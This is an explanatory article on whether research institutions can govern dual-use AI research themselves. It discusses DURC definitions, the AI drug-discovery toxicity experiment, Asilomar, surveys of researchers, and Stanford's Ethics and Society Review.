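# Self-governance by research institutions as a way to oversee dual-use AI research

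## What dual-use AI research is and who can oversee it

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Biologists have the longest experience of governing it. An experiment on how a virus spreads, for example, can help both vaccine makers and attackers. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous lets chemists avoid them, but it would work equally well for finding them.

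Somebody has to decide which of these projects go ahead, with what safeguards, and how much of the results to release. Institutional self-governance leaves those decisions to research institutions, meaning the universities, institutes and company laboratories that employ the researchers and answer for their work. The main alternative is government enforcement, and many systems combine the two.

### What "dual use" means

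The term "dual use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses, and European Union export law still uses it that way. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, counted four definitions, from the legal one to the loose newspaper sense of well-meant research that causes harm when the wrong people get hold of it. Writers on research ethics mostly use the term for research that can bring both benefit and harm, whoever uses it, so misuse by a fraudster or a terrorist matters as much as misuse by an army.

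If "dual use" means only that something can do both good and harm, almost anything qualifies. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) gives the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though it would be strange to blame their manufacturers. The paper considers reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence. AI researchers have not settled whether the definition should include accidents. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) contrasts a definition that covers only intentional harmful reuse with a broader one, and favors the broader one.

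US policy on the life sciences defined a narrower category called dual-use research of concern (DURC). The 2012 definition, which appears in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, covered research whose results someone could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) clarified that "directly" meant the results could do harm "with no, or only minor, modification". The threat also had to be foreseeable, meaning that experts in the field would expect it with more than trivial likelihood. This excluded experiments where a dangerous result was technically possible but highly unlikely.

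A reviewer under the 2024 policy asked three questions. Does the project use a pathogen or toxin on the official list? Would experts expect one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment? And does the institution or funder judge that the results meet the definition of DURC? Much of the review depended on the first question, because a researcher could answer it from the laboratory's inventory. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced the list with a broader judgement of risk, but that judgement still concerns the risk from a biological agent.

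### Why AI research fits the definition badly

Biological research can be screened against a list of dangerous pathogens, but AI research uses data, code and computing power, which look much the same in harmless and dangerous projects. The closest equivalent for AI is a list of capabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability and used one from a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. Its examples include making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and automatically finding software flaws for use in cyberattacks. A biologist knows which virus is in the dish before an experiment starts, but an AI developer may learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

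The life-science rules do little to fill this gap. In 2024 the US government merely encouraged institutions to oversee risky research done only by computer ("in silico"). Its 2026 policy prohibits such work only if a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part.

AI results are also easy to copy. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likens AI to cryptography because both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, and have a very wide range of legitimate applications. A laboratory can lock up a virus and count the vials, but it cannot recall copies of a trained model it has released to the public, and other people can adapt them. Much of the danger is therefore downstream risk, meaning harm from how others use the results after the research ends.

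AI also has a wide range of uses. Hähnel points out that a pattern-recognition algorithm could identify military targets and, with some adaptation, cancer cells. Some scholars conclude that the dual-use label does not fit AI at all. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) cite the argument that information technology is general-purpose and not directly harmful in itself, unlike the products of physics, biology and chemistry.

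Grinbaum and Adomaitis disagree. They took seven categories of worrying experiment that a US biosecurity board drew up in 2007 and rewrote them for language models. For example, they changed "disrupts immunity" to outpacing the tools that detect machine-made text. They also reject the idea that biology is special because its dangers come from nature, since the bird flu viruses that scientists altered in the laboratory did not exist in nature either. Their reply is fair in principle but less useful in practice, because they conclude that powerful generative AI research in general should count as DURC. In biology, the category served to pick a few projects out of many, and one that covers most of a field gives reviewers little guidance.

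### The drug-discovery experiment

One case illustrates these difficulties. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, builds models that predict toxicity so that drug designers can avoid it. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a conference talk on how AI for drug discovery might be misused. While preparing the talk, the company's researchers changed their software to favour toxic molecules. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 candidates that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than those agents.

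Fabio Urbina and three co-authors reported the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a slide talk by Sean Ekins, one of the co-authors and the company's chief executive, reproduces their account of how they had viewed misuse before the experiment. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote. They associated security with pathogens and toxic chemicals, whereas they worked on computers. Even their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not led them to consider it.

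The danger posed by the 40,000 molecules is open to dispute. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the spectre of AI-designed chemical weapons "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already has enough such agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, says that somebody has to make and test an AI-generated biological design before anyone knows whether it works. The molecules were likewise only predictions, far from being weapons. For oversight, it matters more that the people closest to the software had the skill to find the problem within hours but looked only because an outsider asked them to.

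Several people checked the work, but all of them did so after the experiment. The authors withheld details, Spiez reviewed and approved the manuscript before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more of them. Publication took five months and ended, according to Ekins, with the journal accidentally releasing the paper before telling the authors. Ekins advises weighing benefits and risks before starting, and asking "Should the work even be done?"

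### Who can check a project

Williams-Jones (2026) asks in *When Intent Isn't Enough* who is in a position to notice a risk and what they are able or willing to do about it. The ability to notice a risk and the ability to act on it often belong to different people, and Williams-Jones thinks no single actor can oversee how others will use knowledge once it moves into new settings.

The principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project and is responsible for it, sees more of the work than anyone else and sees it earliest. At the design stage, this person can easily change the method, leave out a step or drop the idea. But researchers often aren't in the habit of looking for possible harms. Sam Weiss Evans, in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, argues that scientists are neither trained to consider the social consequences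 of their work nor rewarded for doing so.

A research institution knows less about each project than the researchers do, but it sees a wider range of projects. Its managers control salaries, computers and laboratory access, and its review committees can demand changes or refuse approval. In a company, managers also decide whether to release a model. But committee members depend heavily on what researchers tell them, and the institution stands to gain from any grants, papers or products that result from the work.

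Funders read proposals before the work begins, which is a good time to refuse them or attach conditions, but they can oversee only their own grantees. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) observes that many earlier US frameworks bound only researchers with government grants and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments. This gap matters a good deal for AI because companies pay for the most capable models themselves.

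Journal editors and peer reviewers see the finished manuscript. They can cut details, as they did with the drug-discovery paper, or decline to publish. They either encounter dual-use questions fairly rarely or fail to recognise them. In a 2015 study that Riebe and colleagues cite, 11% of senior editors at engineering and technology journals said they had come across such questions in submissions. An AI researcher can also post a paper and its code online without involving a journal.

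Government officials may hold intelligence about hostile groups that no laboratory has, and they can compel and punish, while a funder or a journal can only refuse to fund or publish. But officials are also furthest from the work, and Williams-Jones notes that governments often regulate a technology only after it has begun to circulate. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the drug-discovery researchers briefed the White House science office after their paper came out, so in that case the laboratory warned the government.

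### Self-governance, enforcement and the mixed model

Under institutional self-governance, the institution doing the research sets or applies the rules, reviews the projects and decides on restrictions. For example, the DFG's *Development of the Topic* records that in 2014 the DFG (Germany's main research funder) and the Leopoldina academy issued recommendations meant to help scholars in all disciplines develop their own principles for handling research risks. AI companies do something similar with frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

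Under government enforcement, a public authority sets binding duties, checks compliance and can impose penalties. The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls certain pathogens and toxins in the United States, works this way. According to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal law sets enforceable penalties for biosafety and biosecurity beyond that programme, and Congress has passed no law creating broad powers to regulate AI.

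Enforced self-regulation is the mixed model, in which institutions review research and a government requires the reviews, audits them and punishes failure. It is easy to mistake for pure self-governance. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, for example, uses the term "self-regulatory bodies" for committees to which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, delegated oversight. If a government requires such a committee and can punish the university for neglecting it, the model is mixed, even when the university picks every member.

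American institutions have three kinds of committee that bear on dual-use work:

- An institutional review board (IRB) is the US form of research ethics committee. It exists to protect the people who take part in studies, such as patients in a drug trial.
- An institutional biosafety committee reviews laboratory work with engineered genetic material. It applies the NIH guidelines, which, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains, prescribe safety practices for creating and handling such material.
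- An institutional review entity (IRE) assesses possibly dangerous life-science research, including the chance that someone will misuse the results. The US government now requires at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

An AI project with no human participants, engineered DNA or biological agents can fall outside the remit of all three. *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (Brenneis, 2025) proposes that research ethics committees review AI projects for dual-use risks, using procedures tailored to those risks.

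### The two claims for self-governance

Supporters of self-governance rely on two claims about how research works, and evidence can count for or against each.

The first is early detection, because people close to the research can see danger sooner than officials can, while changing course is still easy. Brenneis argues that safeguards have to start early in the research process because AI is hard to govern, and so stresses self-governance within scientific communities. The drug-discovery case both supports and weakens this argument. The company's researchers found the danger almost as soon as they looked, but they had worked for decades without looking.

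The second is the claim that review can scale with the field. Each new laboratory brings in people who understand its methods and could review its projects, whereas a central agency has to recruit that expertise from outside. But review also requires that some of these experts have time to read their colleagues' projects and enough independence to reject one.

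## The argument that researchers can spot dangerous work early

Written out as an argument, the early-detection claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers learn about their own work before anyone else does, and they understand it best.
2. A risk costs least to reduce before the results exist.
3. Researchers who think directly about how someone could misuse their work become better at recognising dangerous projects.
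4. So researchers and their institutions should do the reviewing.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises are about noticing a danger, but a reviewer also has to judge how serious it is and be willing to stop the project. The weakest part of the argument is its unstated premise that researchers who notice a danger will weigh it fairly and act on what they find.

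### Who makes the argument

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the trained version for fear of fake news. Khurana, a technology policy analyst, then argued that the research community was "best poised" to shape what gets developed, because policymakers move too slowly and understand too little of new technology to regulate it, while journalists have an incentive to sensationalise. Much of this argument gives reasons to think officials would do the job badly, but that doesn't show researchers would do it well. Khurana also concedes that many papers in prestigious AI journals have few applications outside surveillance, and that researchers intent on beating benchmarks (standard tests of a system's performance) may not realise it.

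Brenneis proposes early measures including checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers file a plan of the study before they begin it. Ethics committees would also review the projects, much as they do in medical research, so the proposal supports starting oversight early without leaving researchers to judge their own projects alone.

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, treats governance as everything that steers a technology, including scientists' training, their laboratories' expectations, what professional societies teach, and the law. Sundaram argues that science is too varied, and its incentives too mixed, for top-down control to be enough, but doesn't propose abandoning formal rules. Research culture already influences scientists when they choose projects that no regulator has heard of.

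The best-known example of scientists catching a danger early is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, which Sundaram examines. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them wrote to the US national academies that the hazards deserved serious study, and Paul Berg, whose Stanford laboratory had done some of the work, led a public call to postpone certain experiments. No one had been harmed yet, and there was no data showing that anyone would be. As far as anyone can tell, scientists everywhere held off. About 150 molecular biologists then met at Asilomar and agreed to match laboratory containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Their recommendations became the basis for much of the later regulation.

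So researchers saw a hazard before outsiders did, and they acted on it even though this hindered their own work. But they left biological warfare off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers had defined the issue as a technical problem and excluded possible abuses of the research. The scientists closest to the work were alert to accidents but set aside deliberate misuse, which reviewers of dual-use research most need to find.

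### Collingridge's dilemma

In a 1980 book on the social control of technology, David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change early on, because few people have invested in it or come to depend on it, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built products on it and people have organised their work around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

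One argument for self-governance is that researchers are often the only people present while a system is still easy to change. A regulator who first hears about the system after it is finished has to seek changes when they are harder to make.

The argument is limited because being present early doesn't tell a researcher what the technology will do later. At the planning stage, an official would know little about the eventual effects, and the researcher might not know much more. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) observe in *Thorny Roses*, a paper on misuse of language technology, that harms are often easier to identify once the data, code or model exists. They designed their checklist for researchers partly for those later stages.

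How much early detection matters depends on what the research produces. A dangerous virus is a hazard from the moment someone makes it. Developers can often test an AI model after training it and before releasing it, when they know far more about it than they did at the planning stage and have lost little control over it. Changes to an AI model are easiest to make before the results exist, but a review at that point is also the least informed. A single review at the proposal stage would miss any capability that only testing reveals. Research that produces a method leaves less opportunity for a later review, because readers can use the method as soon as the paper appears.

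Waiting also has a drawback, because a team that has spent months and most of its computing budget on a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

### Knowing a method and knowing an attacker

Researchers learn the technical details of their work first, but judging how it might be misused also requires knowledge of the people who might misuse it. A team that builds a system for writing persuasive messages knows how fluent the messages are and what they cost to produce. Whether a gang of fraudsters would want the system depends on what the gang uses now, what it pays its writers, and whether writing is the hard part of the fraud (moving the money may be harder). The team probably knows none of this, so it could dismiss a tool that criminals would find very useful or restrict one that they have no use for. Police officers and bank investigators may know the answers without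 understanding the model.

Many scientists haven't learned to ask such questions. Sundaram suggests that researchers under everyday pressures are likely to think of risk only in terms of their own and their labmates' safety. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) cites studies from several countries, including the United Kingdom, Kenya and Ukraine, in which practising life scientists showed little awareness of how someone could misuse their research.

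Even security researchers, who study attacks for a living, often leave misuse out of their papers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking and defending language technology. Of these, 51% did not discuss ethics, and only 37% mentioned misuse. The researchers also disagreed about whether such work could do harm. Some who had built defences wrote that misuse was unlikely or even impossible, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

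Part of the silence may be innocent. Many of these papers tested attacks on older models or on simple ones the researchers had trained themselves, so the authors may have seen no real victim. But the disagreement over defences suggests that some researchers had not thought the matter through from an attacker's side. If they had, they would have seen that a published defence also shows attackers what they must get past. Specialists in attacks recognised this in some papers and missed it in others.

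### Whether looking for misuse makes researchers better at finding it

Supporters can reply that researchers will learn to notice misuse if they work on the question directly. Sundaram's evidence comes from community biology laboratories, where people do biology outside universities and companies. In interviews, Sundaram found a good deal of self-government in these laboratories, though outsiders often imagine them as lawless. Some screen applicants, require people to work in pairs or groups, and make a code of ethics a condition of membership. Members also help run the laboratories, which Sundaram argues makes them more sensitive to safety and security.

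This is plausible, though interviews are a weak test of it. Sundaram notes that members have a large incentive to appear responsible, which presumably also affects what they tell an interviewer. The interviews don't measure how many dangerous projects the members caught, or how many they would have caught without the extra involvement.

The drug-discovery experiment is more direct evidence, although it is only one case. The researchers already had the expertise and lacked only a reason to apply it. Evans argued in Issues in Science and Technology that whether anyone asks if an AI tool could do harm depends heavily on institutional culture, economics and politics. If so, an institution that wants early warnings has to routinely ask its experts about possible harms rather than wait for them to volunteer concerns.

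Asking researchers whether their work is dangerous doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the answer. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined papers that present AI agents able to break into computer systems with little or no human help. The 2026 revision covers 54 papers. Researchers recognised that their work was dual-use in 57% of them, but reported a concrete step to reduce the danger in only 15%.

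Some researchers may have taken precautions that their papers don't mention. But these researchers were building tools whose only function is attack, so the potential for misuse was about as obvious as it ever gets. If working closely on a project reliably led researchers to take precautions, it should have done so here.

### What AI researchers say about misuse

Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers anonymously online from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so their results describe an earlier period in the field. They advertised the survey on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who took part, the analysis covers only the 48 who answered all 23 questions. Most worked in universities, PhD students were the largest group, and nearly all were in Europe or North America.

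In the survey, 77% of respondents said the potential misuse of their research was somewhat or very important to them, and 46% said they thought about it "often" or "always". When respondents were asked to describe what they did to limit misuse, the most common answer was nothing (31.8%), while 22.7% said they tried to choose tasks they thought were hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt that their institution supported them in preventing misuse.

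When asked, these researchers could name possible harms from the tasks they worked on, including disinformation, surveillance and the oppression of minorities. They tended to consider misuse while forming ideas and writing papers, and less often after submission. This pattern gives some support to the early-detection argument, but many of them did nothing about the harms they could name.

The survey had only 48 respondents, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for the field. Kaffee and colleagues point out that people already interested in misuse were more likely to finish the survey. If so, the true share of researchers who thought about misuse often was probably lower than 46%. Even some in this group dissented, with "Please don't ruin science" among their written responses.

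Newer surveys provide only partial evidence. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* reports an October 2024 survey of a specialist group with 400 to 500 members on its mailing list. Only 23 replied. They named many harms, including scams, impersonation and manipulation, and seven said that some research topics were out of bounds. Two saw little point in the question, and one called it "ridiculous" because a person could also do harm with matches or a hammer. The survey's author warns that the respondents are probably not representative.

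Larger surveys have asked about AI in general. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers about their values, their visions of AI's future and the role of the public (*Visions, values, voices*, 2025). More than 4,000 researchers took part, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*. Tech Brew (2025) reported survey results in which 77% of AI researchers named misinformation among their main concerns and 59% named increases in cybercrime, while 54% thought that AI has more benefits than risks.

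A researcher can worry about cybercrime in general without suspecting that their own next paper will help a criminal. Self-governance depends on that more specific suspicion, which the large surveys barely measure.

### Who should weigh the risk

When a researcher notices a possible misuse, somebody has to decide whether the benefits justify going ahead. In *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, Lev and Keren (2025) examine what they call the maximalist claim, that scientists alone are responsible for dealing with the risk because they are well placed to judge how others could misuse their studies.

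Before testing that claim, Lev and Keren respond to the view that scientists have no such duty. On this view, scientific knowledge is so valuable that scientists should spend their time only on producing it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, discusses a related position called "scientific isolationism", roughly the view that scientists may make their decisions without morally appraising how people are likely to use the results. Lev and Keren answer that the value of knowledge does not always outweigh the risk of misuse, so scientists cannot ignore that risk altogether.

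Lev and Keren then consider two ways in which scientists might carry the whole responsibility. One is the precautionary principle, which broadly says that a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proof of it. They object that it gives scientists little guidance. In AI, for example, almost any capable system has some conceivable harmful use, so a researcher who applied the principle strictly would stop nearly everything. One who applied it loosely could justify carrying on as before. Williams-Jones similarly argues that too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm, while too much constrains research through fear.

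The other way is to weigh risks against benefits. This gives researchers a definite task, but Lev and Keren argue that biases and limited knowledge make scientists prone to mistakes in the weighing. They would therefore divide the responsibility between scientists and others who are more likely to reach unbiased and comprehensive conclusions.

A researcher may be the best person to raise an alarm without being the right person to decide what happens next. This is the best answer to the early-detection argument because it is compatible with all three of the stated premises. Sundaram draws a related distinction between being "an authority" on a subject and being "in authority" over it.

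Outside reviewers also have weaknesses. They may misunderstand the method, and a reviewer who expects blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful discovery has a reason to be too cautious. Lev and Keren's solution works only if the review gains more in impartiality than it loses in knowledge, which will depend on the project. A panel can easily follow the dispute over a persuasive-text system, but an obscure training technique may make sense to only ten people, most of whom work together.

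### Ignorance, wishful judgement and concealment

A researcher who fails to report a dangerous project may not have seen the danger, may have seen it and played it down, or may have understood it and kept quiet. A reader can't tell which of these happened in the 43% of papers Happe and Cito reviewed that didn't mention dual use.

Researchers who work closely on a system learn what it can do, often before anyone else could find out, but the work doesn't teach them who might want to misuse it or what those people lack. Teaching can help with that, and so can regular contact with people who deal with crime or weapons. Sundaram would add compulsory modules on this material to science degrees, so that students think about misuse before they have projects to defend.

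Closeness to a project may well make wishful judgement worse, because the person who knows the project best has usually invested the most in it and stands to gain the most from its publication. One of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents described looking for niche tasks that "(hopefully)" nobody could generalise into something harmful. Choosing safer tasks is sensible, but the respondents who relied on this strategy did not describe how they told safe tasks from dangerous ones. More technical knowledge wouldn't correct wishful judgement, but a reviewer with no stake in the result might, provided that the researcher has described the project honestly.

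Close knowledge of the work doesn't protect against concealment when the person who knows it best is the one hiding the danger. Surveys and published papers are also poor tools for measuring how often researchers hide risks. Williams-Jones suggests that one cause is that people sometimes use "dual use" to accuse a researcher of recklessness, which tends to shut down discussion and can create a "culture of silence". An institution that treats every report of a risk as an admission of wrongdoing will probably receive fewer reports.

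Colleagues can sometimes see risks that a principal investigator prefers not to mention. A PhD student who runs the experiments may know as much about them as the principal investigator does. But Sundaram points out that students in the natural sciences depend on the principal investigator for money, equipment and direction, and that speaking up can damage their careers. Students need someone outside the laboratory to tell, who has enough authority to act without the principal investigator's consent.

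## How an institution reviews an AI project

Most American universities already have a committee outside the laboratory that can hold up a project, the institutional review board (IRB). But an IRB can rarely do anything about the misuse of an AI result. Under section 46.111 of the Common Rule, the federal rules on research with human subjects, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board reviewing a wearable stress sensor would therefore ask whether the volunteers' data are safe, but not whether employers will later use the sensor to watch their staff.

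Many AI projects never reach an institutional review board. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that the Common Rule covers research about people, so boards like Stanford University's consider studies of algorithms outside their remit. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), boards have been rare in computer science but are becoming more common as AI researchers work with psychologists and neuroscientists.

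Elisa Hurley, the executive director of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, asked whether regulators should delete the exclusion or leave the risk of misuse to separate bodies. She wrote that research has traditionally accepted that risk in the name of academic freedom. One reader replied that boards can already get around the exclusion, because they must weigh the importance of the knowledge a study will produce and could count knowledge that hurts people as a negative. But the same reader recalled a meeting where it became clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. A board that can block a study because of what its results might lead to can also block it for political reasons, which is a fair argument for keeping the exclusion and having another body consider misuse.

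*Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists ethics bodies outside the IRB system at Microsoft Research (set up in 2013), Google DeepMind (2019) and Stanford (2020). Stanford has published by far the most detail about how its review works.

### Stanford's review, step by step

AI research at Stanford often doesn't require an IRB's approval, but it does need funding, so the founders of the university's Ethics and Society Review tied the review to grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI runs one competition for large projects and another for small "seed" grants, and it doesn't release the money until the review is complete.

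The researcher submits a statement of about one page with the grant proposal. *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the Stanford Ethics and Society Review's instructions for applicants, suggests three parts for each risk: a description of the risk, a principle that anyone in the field should follow to reduce it, and a commitment to a feature of the project that puts the principle into practice. In one example, employers or authoritarian governments might repurpose sensors for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment is to run the software on the user's own device and keep the data there.

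In early statements, researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, which made the project sound safer without changing it. The organisers responded by requiring applicants to commit to a way of addressing each risk.

HAI first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and forwards only those it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each proposal, including one who knows the broad field and another who brings a different perspective. In the first year, the panel came from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. Each reader scores their concern from 1 to 5 and comments on whether the researchers have found the main risks and dealt with them in the design. The chairs use the scores, which applicants never see, to choose which projects the whole panel will discuss.

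Every applicant receives the readers' comments, with the readers' names removed. If the panel has little concern, it recommends the project for funding straight away. Otherwise the researchers must reply. One of the chairs then takes over the correspondence, partly so that readers don't fall out with colleagues they have criticised. The chair passes the reply to the readers, sends back their assessment, and arranges a meeting if email doesn't settle the matter. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this exchange takes one to two weeks, and the researchers' new commitments go into an addendum to their statement.

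The panel then makes a recommendation to HAI, which keeps the final decision. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

### What the panel found

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and sent 16 back for a reply. These were all six large projects but only ten of the 35 seed projects (29%). The panel eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues analysed the 35 seed projects. Dual use, which they defined as someone co-opting the technology for nefarious purposes, came up in ten of the researchers' statements and in the panel's comments on eight projects. The researchers most often raised unrepresentative data (18 statements). Fourteen statements also covered matters an IRB is responsible for, such as participants' safety. David Magnus, one of the founders, gives an example in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. A team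 developing wearable robots had thought carefully about every risk to its volunteers but had not considered the privacy problems that would arise when people wore them outside the laboratory.

The panel raised at least one issue that the researchers had missed on 26 of the 35 projects. This is good evidence that outside readers see things researchers don't, though the count includes minor issues as well as serious ones. The panel was less good at suggesting what to do, and offered specific ways to reduce a risk only six times. One medical researcher complained that the review hadn't helped with the hard part, which was judging how important each concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it.

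One of the seed projects shows how hard it is to deal with misuse even after someone has noticed the risk. The team was building models to interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability work. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had the resources to collect the data needed to train their own. They promised to concentrate on sustainability. The panel objected that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, but approved the project without asking for a reply.

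The other team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work and recognised that employers and repressive governments might misuse it. The panel asked which design features would address this. The researchers explained how they would protect data but not what would happen after a company commercialised the sensor. They then promised to explain the privacy-preserving parts of their design in every paper about it, and the panel accepted. The first team's promise to work on sustainability doesn't bind anyone else who uses its models, and a company can ignore the second team's advice.

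Stanford HAI (2024), in a submission to the US National Science Foundation, describes a later case that more closely resembled the drug-discovery experiment. A team proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. The examples in the instructions helped the researchers realise that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for help.

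A form had prompted the team to look for misuse, but neither the team nor the panel had a ready answer about what to do next. Panel members and others at Stanford later wrote a framework for limiting the misuse of AI in biomedicine, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2024. Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) summarises its recommendations, which include restricting access to models and having a procedure for stopping a project whose risks outweigh its benefits.

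### What the survey figures can and can't show

Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the lead researchers on the seed projects and received responses from 23 of the 35 projects. All the respondents said they would go through the review again, although 37% of those whose projects had passed without a reply would do so only if required. Overall, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, but with so few responses, the margin of error runs from 37% to 77%.

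Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a more modest effect. Four could name a concrete change they had made, including one who had rewritten the main research question around privacy. Six more expected the review to influence their work but couldn't yet say how. One said the panel's advice had come too late because the team had already collected its data.

One engineer said the statement worked because the team knew a panel would read it and didn't want to be embarrassed, so its members spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology". If that is typical, much of the benefit comes before the panel reads the statement.

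None of this measures whether the review prevented harm. Researchers answered soon after receiving their grants, before most of them had results that anyone could misuse. The study had no comparison group of projects that skipped the review, and nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few interviewees had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than the average AI researcher. Although 73% of respondents thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, criminals can still misuse a project that avoids criticism.

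A better test would be to check, a year or two later, what became of the commitments, such as whether the stress-sensor team's papers explained its privacy design and whether any company had adopted that design. The founders planned to revisit commitments through researchers' annual grant reports. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the latest call for proposals, requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but doesn't list ethics commitments among the topics to cover.

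### Where the programme stands

The review has continued past its trial period and grown. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in research funding, from over 250 researchers. Its reviewers or applicants had raised deliberate misuse in 61% of HAI projects. In the first year the share was at most 51%, assuming the panel and the researchers never raised dual use on the same project. The share may have risen because AI has become easier to misuse, but the instructions now also list dual use among the common risks, which encourages applicants to mention it.

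The 2026 call still requires a one-page statement, and the review's recommendations are among HAI's criteria for choosing projects. HAI expected to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. The Stanford Daily reported in 2023 that researchers had also asked the panel for advice on projects outside the grant competition.

It is harder to say who has copied Stanford's review. Stanford EST Hub's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023) reports that several major technology companies, which it does not name, were using the review as a model, and that the European Commission's ethics service was studying it. Microsoft's programme is older, and the founders of Stanford's review say they drew on it. There is evidence of interest elsewhere, but outsiders can check little about how any copy works.

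### Other instruments

Stanford's review starts with an open question about what could go wrong, while other tools start with a list. Some of those tools leave the final judgement to the researcher.

The Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research institute in Michigan, has a formal approval process, set out in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), for work on listed pathogens and toxins, including work done only by computer. Hattab (2026), in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, proposes a three-phase assessment for institutions that use AI in biology and medicine. Grinbaum and Adomaitis offer criteria for classifying research on language models. Kaffee and colleagues provide a checklist for researchers to fill in themselves. In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, issued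 six recommendations for publishing AI research responsibly.

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | A one-page statement and a grant proposal | A recommendation to the funder and written commitments |
| Van Andel Institute's policy | A notice naming the pathogen or toxin and the expected outcome | Permission or refusal, a plan to reduce the risk, and annual reports |
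| Hattab's assessment | A life-science or biomedical project that uses AI | A decision after a risk–benefit analysis and repeated review |
| Grinbaum and Adomaitis's criteria | A description of research on generative AI | A judgement on whether it is DURC |
| The Kaffee checklist | The researcher's answers about data, code or a model | A record of possible misuse, with no approval or refusal |
| The Partnership on AI's recommendations | The researcher's account of likely consequences | Fuller disclosure in papers and earlier internal review |

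The Van Andel policy is the most specific of these. It bans most laboratory work with the listed agents. Computer work on them needs no approval unless the researcher can reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, such as a new toxin or an agent that standard tests are worse at detecting. The researcher must then notify the vice president for research protections and can't start without approval. The vice president consults the institute's biosafety committee and other experts as needed, and aims to reply within 60 days. After approval, the researcher must report every year and give prompt notice if the risk increases. Breaking the rules can lead to dismissal.

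This goes further than the federal policy of the time, which only encouraged such oversight. It also provides the follow-up that Stanford's published process lacks. But the vice president hears about a project only if the researcher recognises that it qualifies, and researchers often don't check. The list also omits nerve agents, so an AI chemistry project like the drug-discovery experiment would probably not have triggered a review. Stanford's panel sees every project that HAI wants to fund, whatever the researcher thinks of the risk, so it is more likely to catch a danger the researcher has missed.

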